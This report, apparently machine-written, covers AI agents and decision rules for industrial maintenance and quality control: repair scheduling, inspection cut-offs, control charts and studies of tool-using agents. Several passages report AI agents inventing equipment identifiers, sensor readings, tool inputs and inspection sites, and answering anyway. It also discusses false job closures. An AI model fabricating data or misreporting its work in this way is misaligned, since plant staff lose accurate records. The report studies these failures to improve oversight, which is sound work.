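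In *Branching out*, Koutas and Straub (2026) extend their cost rule to machines with several parts that share fixed costs. In simulations of a two-part system, the extended rule cost up to 35% less over the long run than simpler rules with tuned thresholds. The simulations assumed that every replacement is perfect and instantaneous, which makes the problem easier than a real one but doesn't favour any of the rules.

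The plant has to decide separately when to order spare parts. Ordering a day later saves a day of storage if the pump outlasts the delivery, but adds a day of downtime if it fails first. A simple rule is to order when the chance of failure within the delivery time exceeds the daily storage cost divided by the daily cost of downtime. If storage costs $20 a day and downtime costs $2,000, the plant should order once that chance exceeds 1%, well before it would schedule the repair. In the earlier of their two papers, Koutas and Straub found that the choice of ordering rule mattered far more than that of replacement rule. The rules differed by hundreds of percent when measured against a planner that knew every failure date.

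When repair crews are limited, the decision to repair one machine affects when others can be repaired. *Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty* (Baranowski and Bauer, 2026) reports a simulation of four machines over six periods, with room for one, two or three repairs in each. The simulation compared schedules chosen for the lowest average cost with schedules that also gave weight to the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes. At best, the cautious schedules cut the cost of those worst outcomes by 13.4%, with almost no increase in average cost. One repair slot per period left little room to move jobs. When the forecasts of remaining life were very uncertain, caution made almost no difference because the scheduler could not identify which machines to repair sooner.

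Four machines, each repaired in one of six periods or not at all, give 2,401 combinations, and Baranowski and Bauer checked every one that the crew could carry out. Twenty machines would give about 80 quadrillion. Larger plants therefore need an optimiser, which searches for a cheap schedule without checking every combination. The optimiser treats production windows and deliveries as constraints, such as "no work on line 2 before Friday". Reinforcement learning is an alternative in which a program tries actions in a simulation, receives a penalty for each cost, and gradually learns a policy for choosing the next action.

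### Planned and learned schedules compared

*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) tested both approaches at Hitachi on recordings of six bearings that had run to failure. One crew could service one bearing per step, for 8,000 steps. Each service cost 25 units and each running bearing cost 1 unit per step. The penalty for a failure ranged from 100 to 10,000 units.

The planner searched 20 steps ahead for the cheapest schedule with no failures, carried out the first action, then planned again. Two reinforcement learning methods, DQN and PPO, treated failures only as a cost. A simple rule serviced any bearing with less than 25% of its life left. Each cell below gives the total cost, then the average number of failures, assuming a serviced bearing repeats its original life.

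| Method | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 5,000 | Penalty of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 231,336; 0 | 231,336; 0 | 231,336; 0 |
| Planner | 49,176; 0 | 49,176; 0 | 49,176; 0 |
| DQN | 8,134; 6.0 | 37,534; 6.0 | 66,856; 5.7 |
| PPO | 15,918; 5.2 | 47,427; 2.6 | 54,780; 1.2 |

DQN's costs look low at low penalties because it learned to do almost no maintenance. All six bearings failed, and the learned policies could not service a failed bearing. Lee and colleagues suggest that the method gave too little weight to distant events. With their settings, a cost 500 steps ahead carries about 1% of the weight of an immediate one, and even the shortest-lived bearing lasted 515 steps.

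A simpler explanation is the cost formula, which includes a cost for running a bearing but none for the production lost after it fails. The six bearings ran for a total of 7,534 steps before failing, and adding six penalties of 100 gives exactly DQN's cost of 8,134. By the same arithmetic, letting every bearing fail costs less than the planner's schedule whenever the penalty is below about 6,900. At those penalties, DQN's policy was reasonable given a badly designed cost formula. DQN's behaviour barely changed when Lee and colleagues made it give more weight to distant events, which also suggests that the formula was the cause.

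The planner's advantage over the simple rule also needs careful interpretation. The simple rule's total implies that the crew serviced a bearing in about 7,600 of the 8,000 steps, which no real plant would do. The planner needed only 49 services, close to the minimum, because it had each bearing's true remaining life and could run the bearing almost to failure. With the forecasting errors described in the previous section, some of those bearings would have failed before they were serviced. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the planner with such errors, and that it had no failures because they had forbidden failures.

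They also tried two ways to make the learned policies safer. Multiplying the failure penalty by ten during training had no reliable effect. Requiring PPO to act whenever any bearing had less than 25% of its life left cut its failures to between 0 and 2.3 per run, but it then cost more than the planner at every failure penalty. PPO still chose which bearing to service, so it could send the crew to the wrong one.

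For a plant where some failures are unacceptable, the study supports using a planner with an explicit limit. Computing time is little obstacle at this size, since the planner made 8,000 decisions in 90 minutes, or less than a second for each, though a larger fleet would take longer. None of these methods requires a language model. An agent could call a planner as a tool and focus on supplying the right costs, deadlines and stock levels, but a mistake in any of them would produce a schedule that looks reliable but is wrong.

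### From an alert to a closed job

An agent may write to several systems while carrying out one repair. The table shows a typical arrangement for the vibrating pump, though plants divide the records differently.

| Step | Where the agent writes | Example of a wrong entry | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Condition-monitoring platform | Marks a real alarm as noise | Nobody examines the pump |
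| Evidence | Notes attached to the alert | Uses a neighbouring pump's readings | Later steps address the wrong machine |
| Diagnosis | Failure code in the maintenance management system | Gives "bearing wear" for a misaligned coupling | Technicians replace a sound bearing and the vibration returns |
| Priority | Job list in the maintenance management system | Gives "routine" for an urgent job | The pump waits behind less important work |
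| Parts | Inventory or purchasing system | Reserves a bearing of the wrong size | The crew stops the pump but cannot repair it |
| Work order | Maintenance management system | Omits the step that isolates the power | A technician may be injured |
| Scheduling | Maintenance calendar and production plan | Books a time when the line must run | The plant loses production or the crew's time |
| Closing | Work order and equipment history | Records a repair that nobody made | The fault remains but the job leaves the list |

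An early error can easily carry through the sequence because each step treats the previous entry as fact. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) report in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* that language-model agents have invented equipment identifiers and sensor readings in tests. Maldeniya advises plants to check recommendations against the official maintenance, inventory and planning records and to send any mismatch to a person. This check would catch an invented pump number, but not a real number for the wrong pump.

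Zhou and Patel's agent recommends maintenance jobs from alerts and ranks them by how often the alerts occur and how severe they are. This is practical where nobody has recorded the cost of a failure, but the ranking can differ from one based on the cost rule. For example, a loose sensor that triggers 40 alerts a week may rank above a pump with one early sign of an expensive failure.

A wrongly deferred job can look like a success. Suppose the agent postpones the pump's repair to the next stop because it estimates a 3% chance of failure, when the true chance is 9%. In 91 of 100 such cases, the pump survives and the plant saves $9,000. In each of the other nine, the deferral costs an extra $171,000. The average loss is $7,200 per deferral, but a manager who reviews five or six of them will probably see only savings.

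A deferred job stays on the list, where a planner can find it. Closing a job without doing the work removes it from the list and creates a false record that can mislead people and software for years. If the history wrongly shows a new bearing, the next scheduled replacement is pushed to a later date. When the vibration returns, an agent that reads the history may rule the bearing out, much as the record of the new coupling changed the diagnosis in the first example. A plant can reduce this risk by requiring a technician's confirmation and a normal vibration reading after restart before any person or program closes the job.

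False closures can also affect later forecasts. Augury, which sells machine monitoring, explains in *Role-Based AI Agents for Manufacturing* that its agents learn from how technicians resolved a fault and whether they accepted the recommendation. If the record shows a repair that never took place, the agent learns from a false example.

### What deployed agents do without help

Suppliers' descriptions suggest that agents now do much of the analysis and paperwork, while people still make most of the decisions. Augury describes a Reliability Agent that monitors machines, identifies the likely fault, drafts a work order with parts and safety notes, and proposes a time for the repair. A Maintenance Agent can look up the previous repair and suggest who should do the job. Planners and technicians approve the work and carry it out. Augury also describes an agent that orders the part itself and sends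 a robot to inspect a pump, but explicitly places this in the future.

The industrial automation company Rockwell Automation (2026) announced in July that it would connect Augury's agent to Fiix MAX, an assistant in its maintenance management software. Augury's agent finds the problem and recommends a repair, and Fiix MAX helps turn the recommendation into a work order. The announcement does not specify who must approve the order. In *Agentic AI*, an interview with the two companies (Koticha, Greenberg and Mohan, 2026), Rockwell's Sunil Koticha says that the connection "automatically" turns a finding into a prioritised work order. The two accounts may be compatible, since creating an order is not the same as sending a technician, but a buyer should ask at which point a person can stop the job.

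Other products leave more to people. Oil Review Middle East's *Rockwell enhances Fiix platform with GenAI capabilities* describes an earlier Fiix product in which teams review and edit a generated work order before sending it to their maintenance system. IBM presents the AI in Maximo, its maintenance software, as a way to surface insights and help prioritise work. All of these descriptions cover what products can do, but they do not show how often customers switch approval off or how often a busy planner approves a draft without reading it.

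### Evidence of benefit

Suppliers' figures for benefits are hard to use. Augury reports that an unnamed glass manufacturer kept 92% uptime despite material shortages, but gives no earlier figure for comparison. It also reports that another manufacturer achieved a 2.5-fold payback within eight months and then extended the system to all 16 of its plants. The extension is some evidence that the customer was satisfied, but Augury does not explain how the payback was calculated. In Rockwell Automation's announcement, Augury claims payback in six months or less for its customers generally, again without giving a method.

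Avi Boublil, research and development director at the Spanish potash producer ICL Iberia, told Augury that a worker can now "do an RCA in a minute". An RCA, or root-cause analysis, is the search for what made a machine fail. The time saving is plausible, and a plant could check it by timing the analyses. Faster diagnosis does not necessarily mean fewer failures, because the diagnosis may be wrong or the repair may wait weeks for a crew. In Augury's own survey of more than 500 manufacturing leaders, 47% named poor data quality as the main barrier to results from AI.

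There is much less independent evidence on downtime and cost. The survey by Thomas and Weiss predates agents built on language models. The savings reported by Koutas and Straub and by Baranowski and Bauer come from simulations of decision rules, without an agent or a real maintenance crew. These results support better scheduling, which a plant can adopt without buying an agent.

A convincing trial would compare similar machines with and without the agent over the same period. Before-and-after figures from one site can mislead, partly because plants tend to buy such systems after a bad year. Breakdowns also vary by chance. If a group of pumps averages 10 a year, the count will fall to 5 or fewer in about one year in 15 even if maintenance doesn't change. Maldeniya recommends recording approval times, manual interventions, causes of delay and what technicians find after each repair, and comparing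 them with a baseline set in advance. The technicians' findings may be the most useful, because they show how many of the agent's work orders sent someone to a machine with nothing wrong.

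## Inspecting products, deciding their fate and correcting the process

An agent that plans repairs makes a few decisions a day, most of which can wait for a human planner, while a quality control station may inspect and judge a part every few seconds. The plant must then decide what to do with the rejected parts and whether to change the process that made them.

### Scoring parts and choosing a cut-off

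An inspection model turns a camera image, or a sensor trace such as the pressure inside a mould, into a score. Developers can train a classifier on labelled images of good and defective parts, so that parts resembling known defects score higher. They can also train an anomaly detector on good parts alone, which can catch defects nobody has seen before but also reacts to harmless changes such as a new shade of plastic.

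In both cases, software compares the score with a cut-off and rejects the parts above it. Suppose a line makes 10,000 housings, of which 1% are defective, and the model detects 98% of the defective housings but wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. It then catches 98 defective housings, misses 2, and rejects 198 of the 9,900 good ones. About two thirds of the 296 rejected housings are good, because good housings far outnumber defective ones. Most warnings about rare machine failures are false for the same reason.

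The plant can trade one error for the other by moving the cut-off. In the table, the middle row is the example above and the other two are invented to show the pattern.

| Cut-off | Defects detected | Good parts rejected | Escaped defects | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.5% | 10 | about 50 |
| Middle | 98% | 2% | 2 | 198 |
| Strict | 99% | 6% | 1 | 594 |

Moving from the middle cut-off to the strict one stops one more defect but rejects 396 more good housings. If each false reject costs $5 in retesting, the change saves money only if an escaped defect costs more than $1,980. A badly fitting lid is unlikely to cost that much, but a crack that exposes live wiring could cost far more. The same model can inspect both products, with a different cut-off for each.

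The number of escapes also depends on the process. If a worn cooling pump raises the share of defective housings to 5%, 10 escape instead of 2 with the same model and cut-off. If the line improves until only 0.1% are defective, about 1 in 20 rejected housings is defective, and staff may start to pass rejects without checking them carefully.

Many plants inspect rejected parts a second time. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it cuts the false rejects from 198 to about 4. But it also passes about 2 of the 98 defects that the first check caught, which doubles the escapes to 4. Assuming independence is optimistic, because if one model misclassifies a reflection as a scratch, another model that examines the same image may well do the same.

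Inspection models need examples of defective parts to train on, but a good production line produces few and a new product has none yet. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) describes how Siemens deals with this at its electronics factory in Erlangen, which makes more than a thousand products a year. Siemens creates a virtual prototype of a new circuit board and uses it to generate synthetic training images before production starts. NVIDIA says this could cut time to market by up to 40%, but that figure doesn't measure how many real defects the resulting model catches.

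### General-purpose models as inspectors

Multimodal language models accept images as well as text, so in principle one model could spot a defect, look up its severity and send an alert. *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (Quan, 2026) tested this on 26,803 photographs of power lines and their fittings, taken during drone and field inspections and covering 31 types of defect. To keep the photographs private, Quan used only models that could run locally or met data-security rules.

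When the prompt only listed the possible defects, eight of the nine models named the right defect in fewer than 5% of images, and the best did so in 14.5%. When the prompt included five described examples of each defect, eight models scored between 25% and 44%, while one stayed near 1%. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right label. Gemma3-27b rose from almost zero to 33% with one example per category, so the wording of the labels may have caused some of the failures without examples. A wrong label can mean that the model missed the defect or that it found a real defect but misnamed it, a difference that matters to a repair crew.

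Once the models had recognised a defect, they consulted a grading standard and chose the right severity grade in 90% to 93% of cases. When they had to recognise the defect from the image and then grade it, they were right in only 32% to 43% of cases, because they often failed to recognise it. The model Step3, for example, recognised 40% of defects and graded 91% of those correctly, so its overall success rate was about 36%. Better recognition would help such a system far more than better reasoning about severity.

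Quan also gave the models tools for fetching images, searching a knowledge base, writing reports and sending alerts. The models completed between 3% and 43% of the tasks. Choosing tools well was not enough to complete tasks, since GLM-4.5V picked the right tool more often than Step3 (80% against 71%) but completed fewer tasks (30% against 43%). Some agents invented inspection sites, and others repeated the same tool calls in a loop. When an agent failed to fetch an image, the later steps often failed as well.

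The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones would probably do better. On this evidence, a plant that must run its models locally should use a specialist model to find defects and a language model to look up the grade and write the report.

### Release, hold, rework or scrap

A run of rejected housings calls for a larger decision than a single reject does, because other housings from the same batch may have the same fault and may already have passed inspection.

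Suppose a laboratory test would settle whether a batch is sound, but takes two days. Let q be the chance that the batch is bad, H the cost of holding it for the test, W the cost of reworking or scrapping a bad batch in the warehouse, and R the cost of recalling one from customers. Releasing the batch now costs qR on average. Holding it costs H + qW, if the test is always right. Holding is therefore cheaper when

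q(R − W) > H

This rule has the same form as the one for repairing a pump early. With H = $800, W = $20,000 and R = $100,000, the plant should hold the batch if the chance that it is bad exceeds 1%. The threshold would be even lower if a bad batch could injure someone.

A wrong release is harder to undo than a wrong hold, partly because it takes longer to notice. The test reveals a wrong hold within two days, but the first sign of a wrong release may be a complaint months later, after customers have built the housings into finished pumps.

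As with postponed repairs, a bad policy can look good at first, because a manager sees needless holds soon but wrong releases only later. It makes sense to let an agent place holds on its own but require stronger evidence, or a person's decision, before it lifts one. In some industries, such as pharmaceuticals, the law also limits who may release a batch.

A reworked part should go back through inspection because rework can cause new defects. Reheating a warped housing, for example, may straighten it but crack a corner. The plant should scrap a part when rework would cost more than the part is worth, but it should keep a few bad parts until someone has found the cause of the defect.

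### Tracing a defect to its cause

An agent has to find out which parts share the fault before it can decide how much product to hold. Ren and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a vision model detects a defect and the agent then links it to process settings, the state of the equipment and the batch, and writes a report proposing a remedy.

On the housing line, this could work as follows. The inspection station finds 12 warped housings made between 02:10 and 04:50.

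1. The agent queries the manufacturing execution system, which shows that all 12 came from mould 3.
2. The same delivery of plastic also fed moulds 1 and 2, which made no warped housings. The plastic is therefore an unlikely cause.
3. The historian shows that the flow of cooling water to mould 3 began to fall at 01:40.
4. The last housing from mould 3 that a technician measured and found sound dates from 01:30. The agent holds everything that the mould has made since then.

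At one housing every 30 seconds, a hold that started with the first recorded warped housing would leave 80 earlier suspect parts free to ship. Holding the whole night's output from all three moulds would be safe but needlessly expensive.

This kind of search can easily produce a false cause. If the agent compares the defects with 200 recorded settings, and each has a 5% chance of matching by coincidence, about 10 will match. A language model can write a plausible explanation for any of them. Physical knowledge narrows the list, since warm moulds, for example, are known to warp plastic. An even better check is to restore the flow, change nothing else and see whether the warping stops.

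NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint, a reference design that manufacturers can adapt, combines tracing with disposition. In its example of a circuit-board line, an optical inspection machine raises an alert and a visual inspection agent checks the board again. A robot carries the board to rework, and another agent analyses sensor data, reports the evidence and recommends a correction. Developers decide which of these steps need an operator's review, so the same design could run with frequent human checks or largely automatically.

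### Control charts

Finding the cause of 12 warped housings is easier than deciding whether a small deviation has a cause. Housings differ from one another even when the machine is working perfectly. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* describes control charts as a tool for routinely monitoring quality. They help separate ordinary variation from a real change.

An engineer first measures housings while the process is running normally. Suppose their average width is 100.00 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm. The control chart has a centre line at the average and limits three standard deviations to each side, at 99.85 and 100.15 mm. Each new measurement goes on the chart in order. The limits come from the process, not the customer's specification, so a housing can fall outside them and still be fit to sell.

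According to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, each point from a stable process with normally distributed measurements has a 0.27% chance of falling outside these limits, which means one false alarm every 370 points on average. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecturer explains that three standard deviations is not a special value. A plant can widen the limits if false alarms are expensive and bad parts are cheap, just as it can move the cut-off of an inspection model.

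Small changes take a long time to show up on the chart. If the average width shifts by one standard deviation, it takes 44 housings on average for one to fall outside the limits, compared with two for a shift of three standard deviations. Plotting the averages of groups of four housings reduces the 44 to about 25, because averaging cancels some of the random variation.

False alarms add up here too if an agent watches many charts. With 100 charts that each get a reading every ten minutes, a stable plant would produce about 39 false alarms a day. A multivariate chart, which combines several measurements into one number, can reduce the count.

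Baudin (2024), a manufacturing consultant, stresses that a point outside a control chart's limits should start a search for its cause. Baudin has seen people use the charts to adjust process settings instead, which is not what the charts were meant for. Such adjustments can make things worse.

### Why correcting every error harms a stable process

The statistician W. Edwards Deming showed this with a funnel and a marble. As the Deming Institute describes it, a person drops the marble through the funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to get it to rest as close as possible to a target on the paper. The marble rolls a little differently each time. A natural response is to move the funnel after each drop to make up for the last miss. Deming used the word "tampering" for changes like this, made without first studying what causes the variation.

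The mathematics is short. Let eₖ be the random error of part k. The errors are independent, average zero and have variance s². Let aₖ be the amount by which the machine's setting is off. The deviation of part k from the target is

yₖ = aₖ + eₖ

If nobody touches a correct setting, aₖ is always zero and the variance of the parts is s². Now suppose that an agent cancels each deviation by moving the setting by the same amount in the opposite direction:

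aₖ₊₁ = aₖ − yₖ = −eₖ

The next part's deviation is then

yₖ₊₁ = eₖ₊₁ − eₖ

Each part now carries its own random error plus the previous part's random error with its sign reversed. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the parts becomes s² + s² = 2s².

Doubling the variance raises the standard deviation by 41%. If the customer accepts only housings within 0.15 mm of the target, or three of the original standard deviations, a stable process left alone makes 27 bad housings in 10,000. After the agent starts to correct every error, the process makes about 340.

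Smaller corrections do less harm. If the agent corrects a fraction g of each deviation, the long-run variance is 2s²/(2 − g). Correcting half of each deviation raises the variance by a third, and correcting a fifth raises it by 11%. For a stable process, the best value of g is zero.

Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* quotes another of Deming's funnel rules, which is to set the funnel over the spot where the marble last came to rest. A factory does the same when it matches each part to the previous one instead of to the target. The errors then accumulate, and the variance reaches ks² after k parts. An agent that uses the latest batch to define normal would make this mistake.

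Macgregor (1990) objects in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that active control rarely increases the variance in the continuous process industries, where automatic control has worked very well for decades. A process whose average drifts needs correction. The table adds such a drift to the housing example by moving the average a random step after each part, with a standard deviation of 0.2s.

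| Policy | Variance, stable process | Variance, drifting process |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | s² | 3s² after 50 parts, and rising |
| Correct a fifth of each deviation | 1.11s² | 1.22s² |
| Correct the whole deviation | 2s² | 2.04s² |

Correcting a fifth of each deviation does little harm if the process is stable and helps a lot if it drifts. The right policy therefore depends on how the process varies, which an engineer or agent has to determine before changing anything.

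### An agent told to keep improving

An instruction such as "keep reducing the variation" is risky because even a stable process keeps producing deviations. An agent that responds to each one will add to the variation.

The agent's record may still look good. Suppose the process is stable, and the agent lowers the setting by one standard deviation whenever a housing is two standard deviations too wide. The next housing will be closer to the target in 84% of cases, so the correction will usually seem to have worked. Without the correction, the next housing would have been closer in 95% of cases. Because extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones, a log that pairs each action with the next result will make the agent appear to have caused the improvement.

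An agent that stops collecting data too early can't judge a change fairly. To distinguish a shift of 0.2s from chance with reasonable confidence, a plant needs to compare about 200 parts made before the change with 200 made after it.

In a safer design, the agent has a control chart as a tool and can propose a new setting only after the chart signals a change and the agent has evidence of a cause. Where the process drifts continuously, a fixed controller can make small corrections after each part, and the agent can use weeks of data to review how well the controller is tuned.

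### Tuning a roll-to-roll line

*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with close to this division of work. The system is for lines that unwind a thin film, pass it over driven rollers and wind it up again, for example to make flexible electronics. If the film's tension varies, it can wrinkle or tear. A conventional controller sets the torque of the rollers from moment to moment, while language-model agents choose and tune the controller.

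When the line performs worse than its simulation predicted, an agent looks for the reason and proposes new controller settings. A safety filter then tests them in the simulation. It approves them only if they stay within torque limits, improve performance and still work when the simulated machine's properties vary.

In a test with a sudden change in target tension, the typical tension error (RMSE) fell from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons after two rounds of tuning, compared with 1.62 for model predictive control, a standard advanced controller. In a second test, the film's speed rose tenfold, and three rounds of tuning reduced the error from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons, compared with 1.01 for the standard controller. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the standard controller apparently wasn't tuned in the same way.

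The abstract mentions a "lab-scale" system, but the "real" line in these tests was a second simulation, and Li and colleagues list trials on hardware as future work. They made the test harder by giving the safety filter a wrong model of the line, for example with friction a third too low. But both simulations used the same equations, which assume that the film never slips on a roller, so a filter that relies on them cannot warn of slipping.

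The framework also monitors the line during production and retunes the controller when performance moves more than two standard deviations from its baseline. For a single normally distributed measure, chance variation alone would exceed that limit about once in 22 checks, compared with once in 370 for the usual control chart limit of three standard deviations. The filter should block many pointless changes, but a limit this tight still risks tampering, which means adjusting the process in response to chance variation.

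After an alarm, the agent tries to retune the controller before it looks for the cause. If a roller bearing is wearing out, retuning may restore the tension and silence the alarm while the bearing gets worse. The framework logs the suspected cause for maintenance staff, but this helps only if someone reads the log and issues a work order.

### Choosing settings for metal printing

Correcting a process too often can harm it, and so can optimising it too far. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) studied laser powder bed fusion, in which a laser builds a metal part by melting thin layers of powder. The laser also throws out droplets, called spatter, which can cause defects in later layers. Lowering the energy reduces spatter, but lowering it too far makes the melted pool too shallow to bond with the layer below.

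Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani's agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5, helps engineers choose a laser's power and speed. It uses tools that apply formulas fitted to 279 simulated laser tracks in stainless steel. In 320 of the 325 requests that tested its tool use, it passed the intended power and speed to the formulas. All 65 settings it recommended for achievable goals met every stated limit. When the researchers removed the tools but kept the prompt, the model made up tool calls in 80% of runs.

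The settings predicted to be best often left little margin for error. In 12 of 17 searches, the setting with the least spatter left the melted pool within 10 micrometres of being too shallow. Assuming that power and speed vary by 2%, such settings had a median 94% chance of avoiding the predicted defect regions, and a 77% chance in the worst case. The median fell to 72% when the calculation also included errors in the formulas.

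Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani then added a tool that keeps a margin from every defect boundary. This raised the two medians to almost 100% and 91%, but increased spatter by 36% in the median search. When engineers asked for "safe" or "robust" settings, the agent used this tool in 39 of 40 runs. An engineer who asks only for the least spatter will still get a setting near a defect boundary.

Searching for the best setting also reveals less about the boundary between good and defective settings. When software chose which simulations to add by looking for the lowest spatter, it found a nearly optimal setting after 30 simulations, compared with 52.5 for random choice. But after 100 simulations, its map of the defect regions was less accurate than one built from evenly spread simulations.

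The agent only advises, and nobody has yet compared its defect map with printed metal. That comparison matters because the map depends heavily on one assumed limit, the ratio of depth to width at which the pool of melted metal starts to trap gas. Raising that limit from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the share of settings classed as good from 6% to 29%. If the limit is wrong, an agent can recommend a bad setting even when it follows every instruction correctly.

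### Quality agents in factories

Manufacturers have begun to use agents for quality control on working production lines, but they publish few figures that show how well the agents perform. Control Global's *Rockwell Automation looks within to transform manufacturing* describes an agentic system at Rockwell's Singapore plant that detects defects in components in real time and automates the search for their causes. Bob Buttermore, the company's supply chain chief, credits the plant's transformation with a 25% improvement in quality. That transformation also included mobile robots, design software, chatbots and smart glasses, and Rockwell Automation (2026) counts more than 50 digital and AI tools at the site, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the agentic system.

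NVIDIA's *Pegatron Scales Factory Operations With Visual AI Digital Twins* reports that a vision-language model at Kinsus, a maker of chip substrates, raised the accuracy of defect analysis from 76% to nearly 95% and cut the time it took from days to almost nothing. If the figures are right, errors fell by nearly four fifths. But accuracy combines missed defects and false rejects, and a plant deciding whether to rely on the model would want to see the two separately.

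Other projects are at an earlier stage. Foxconn is building a system that combines machine signals with hundreds of specialised agents, and expects it to improve root-cause analysis time by 80% and reduce machine failures by 10%, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). NVIDIA reports that Wistron, another electronics manufacturer, is building agents to find the causes of problems and control quality on its circuit-board lines.

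More modest products connect inspection to quality records. In August, Rockwell Automation (2026) linked its visual inspection software to its quality management system, so that inspection results feed into quality workflows. This makes defects easier to trace, and a plant can adopt it without giving an agent any role in disposition.

Fixed controllers have long adjusted real equipment without human approval. Among the language-model systems described here, only the roll-to-roll agents demonstrably changed process settings on their own, and only in simulation.

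| System | Where it ran | What it did | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-to-roll agents (Li and colleagues) | Simulation | Retuned a controller | General oversight; the filter approved each change |
| Metal-printing agent (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani) | Formulas fitted to simulations | Recommended power and speed | An engineer decides and sets the machine |
| Power-line agents (Quan) | Real photographs, but no live network | Named and graded defects; called reporting tools | Experts supplied the correct answers |
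| Circuit-board example (NVIDIA) | Reference design, with robot transport shown in a simulator | Inspected, sent to rework, looked for causes | Developers choose which decisions need review |
| Rockwell's Singapore plant (Control Global) | Working factory | Detected defects and looked for causes | The company has not detailed who decides disposition |
| Foxconn's system (Robotics and Automation News) | Under development | Intended to analyse causes and coordinate operations | Not yet established |

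## How agents go wrong when they gather and combine evidence

The agent on the housing line combined records from several databases when it traced 12 warped housings to mould 3. Even if every record was correct, it could have gone wrong by looking up only 8 of the 12 housings, or by mistaking mould 2's water flow for mould 3's. In orchestration errors like these, the tools return correct results, but the agent gathers too few of them or combines them badly. A plant can test its sensors and classifiers without finding such an error. The final answer rarely reveals it either, because the mould and readings in it are real.

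### Missing part of a batch

Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues at the University of Michigan and General Motors designed a test that counts only errors of this kind (*Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, 2026). They used a monitoring system for ultrasonic welding, which joins metal parts of battery packs by clamping them together and vibrating them about 20,000 times a second. Two neural networks use data from four sensors. One classifies the welding tool as new, worn or damaged, and the other classifies the metal surface as clean, polished or contaminated.

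The agents answered questions about a batch, such as which of eight welds showed the most tool wear, or which weld was the first that the network did not classify as made with a new tool. A short script computed the correct answers from the outputs of the same networks, so the networks' mistakes, which they make especially about surfaces, could not count against an agent.

Each model faced six questions three times. In a separate test, it faced 27 rewordings of three of the questions, also three times each.

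| Model | Correct, of 18 | Correct on reworded questions | Cost per reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 98.8% | $0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 98.8% | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 88.9% | $0.32 |
| o4-mini | 17 | 85.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 71.6% | $0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 54.3% | $0.05 |

To find the causes, Ajenifujah and colleagues reran the questions, recording every tool result, and replayed the failures on the four questions that had caused most of the trouble. Of 72 attempts, 15 failed. In ten, the agent never retrieved a value the answer depended on. In four, it had the value but applied the rule wrongly, and in one it invented inputs for a tool.

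In nine of the 15 failures, GPT-4.1 or its smaller version loaded all eight welds before reading any of them. The monitoring software keeps only the most recently loaded weld in memory, so the readings that followed described the last weld. The agent then named the first weld on the list. On one question, GPT-4.1 did this in all three attempts, though it had used only 9 of its 60 permitted tool calls.

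Many models can request several tools in one turn. When the researchers limited GPT-4.1 to one call per turn, it answered all 60 questions correctly, up from 25 under the default setting. This change alone raised it from the weakest model to the level of the strongest. The team is now testing tools that require the weld's number in every call, which might remove the problem altogether.

o4-mini failed differently. It passed invented sensor readings to a tool that takes no input, received an error message each time, and named a weld anyway. Its score of 17 out of 18 hides this habit, which turned up in 87 calls on the reworded questions. Opus's nine errors all came from a question in which five of the eight welds had a probability of wear of almost exactly 1. The right answer depended on a tie-break rule and on differences of a few billionths. A plant has no reason to care which of those five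 welds an agent picks, and would do better to ask for every weld above a limit.

The test covered one process, one set of tools and batches of at most eight, and the two weakest models are among the oldest. It does not show how well newer models would handle a shift's output of several hundred welds, where there are many more values to miss. A script answers every one of these questions exactly, so a plant should use scripts for the questions it asks daily and agents for questions that nobody has written a script for.

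### Overruling a better source

The welding agents had a single source for each fact, but a maintenance agent often has two that disagree, such as a fault classifier and its own reading of the data. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) measured how well language models choose between them.

The main test used 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, 25 of them normal and the rest with one of five faults. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed each run from a numerical summary of 52 measurements. Kim then asked the models again, adding the diagnosis of a specialist model, here a simple statistical classifier. Because a language model's answer can change by chance, Kim also repeated the original request with nothing added.

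On average, the language models were right in 64.67% of cases alone and in 77.43% when given the specialist's diagnosis, but the specialist alone was right in 83.33%. This shortfall of 5.9 points has a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.0, so its size is uncertain. Always choosing the correct diagnosis when either source had it would have raised accuracy to 92.76%.

The table, worked out from Kim's counts, shows where the combined answers went wrong. It covers 1,050 cases, one for each model and run.

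| Right before combining | Cases | Combined answer right | Combined answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Specialist only | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Language model only | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |

The 140 cases are missed corrections, in which the specialist was right and the language model kept its wrong answer. The 15 are harmful acceptances, in which the language model replaced its right answer with the specialist's wrong one. Compared with using the specialist's diagnosis alone, the language models corrected 87 cases and introduced errors in 149.

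Two models responded to the specialist in opposite ways, which the averages hide. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 15 of the corrections it was offered and kept all 15 of the right answers that the specialist contradicted. It started out exactly as accurate as the specialist, and the extra information did not change its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 corrections but gave up 9 of 12 right answers. No model was good at both accepting corrections and keeping right answers. People have the same difficulty when they combine their judgement with a model's.

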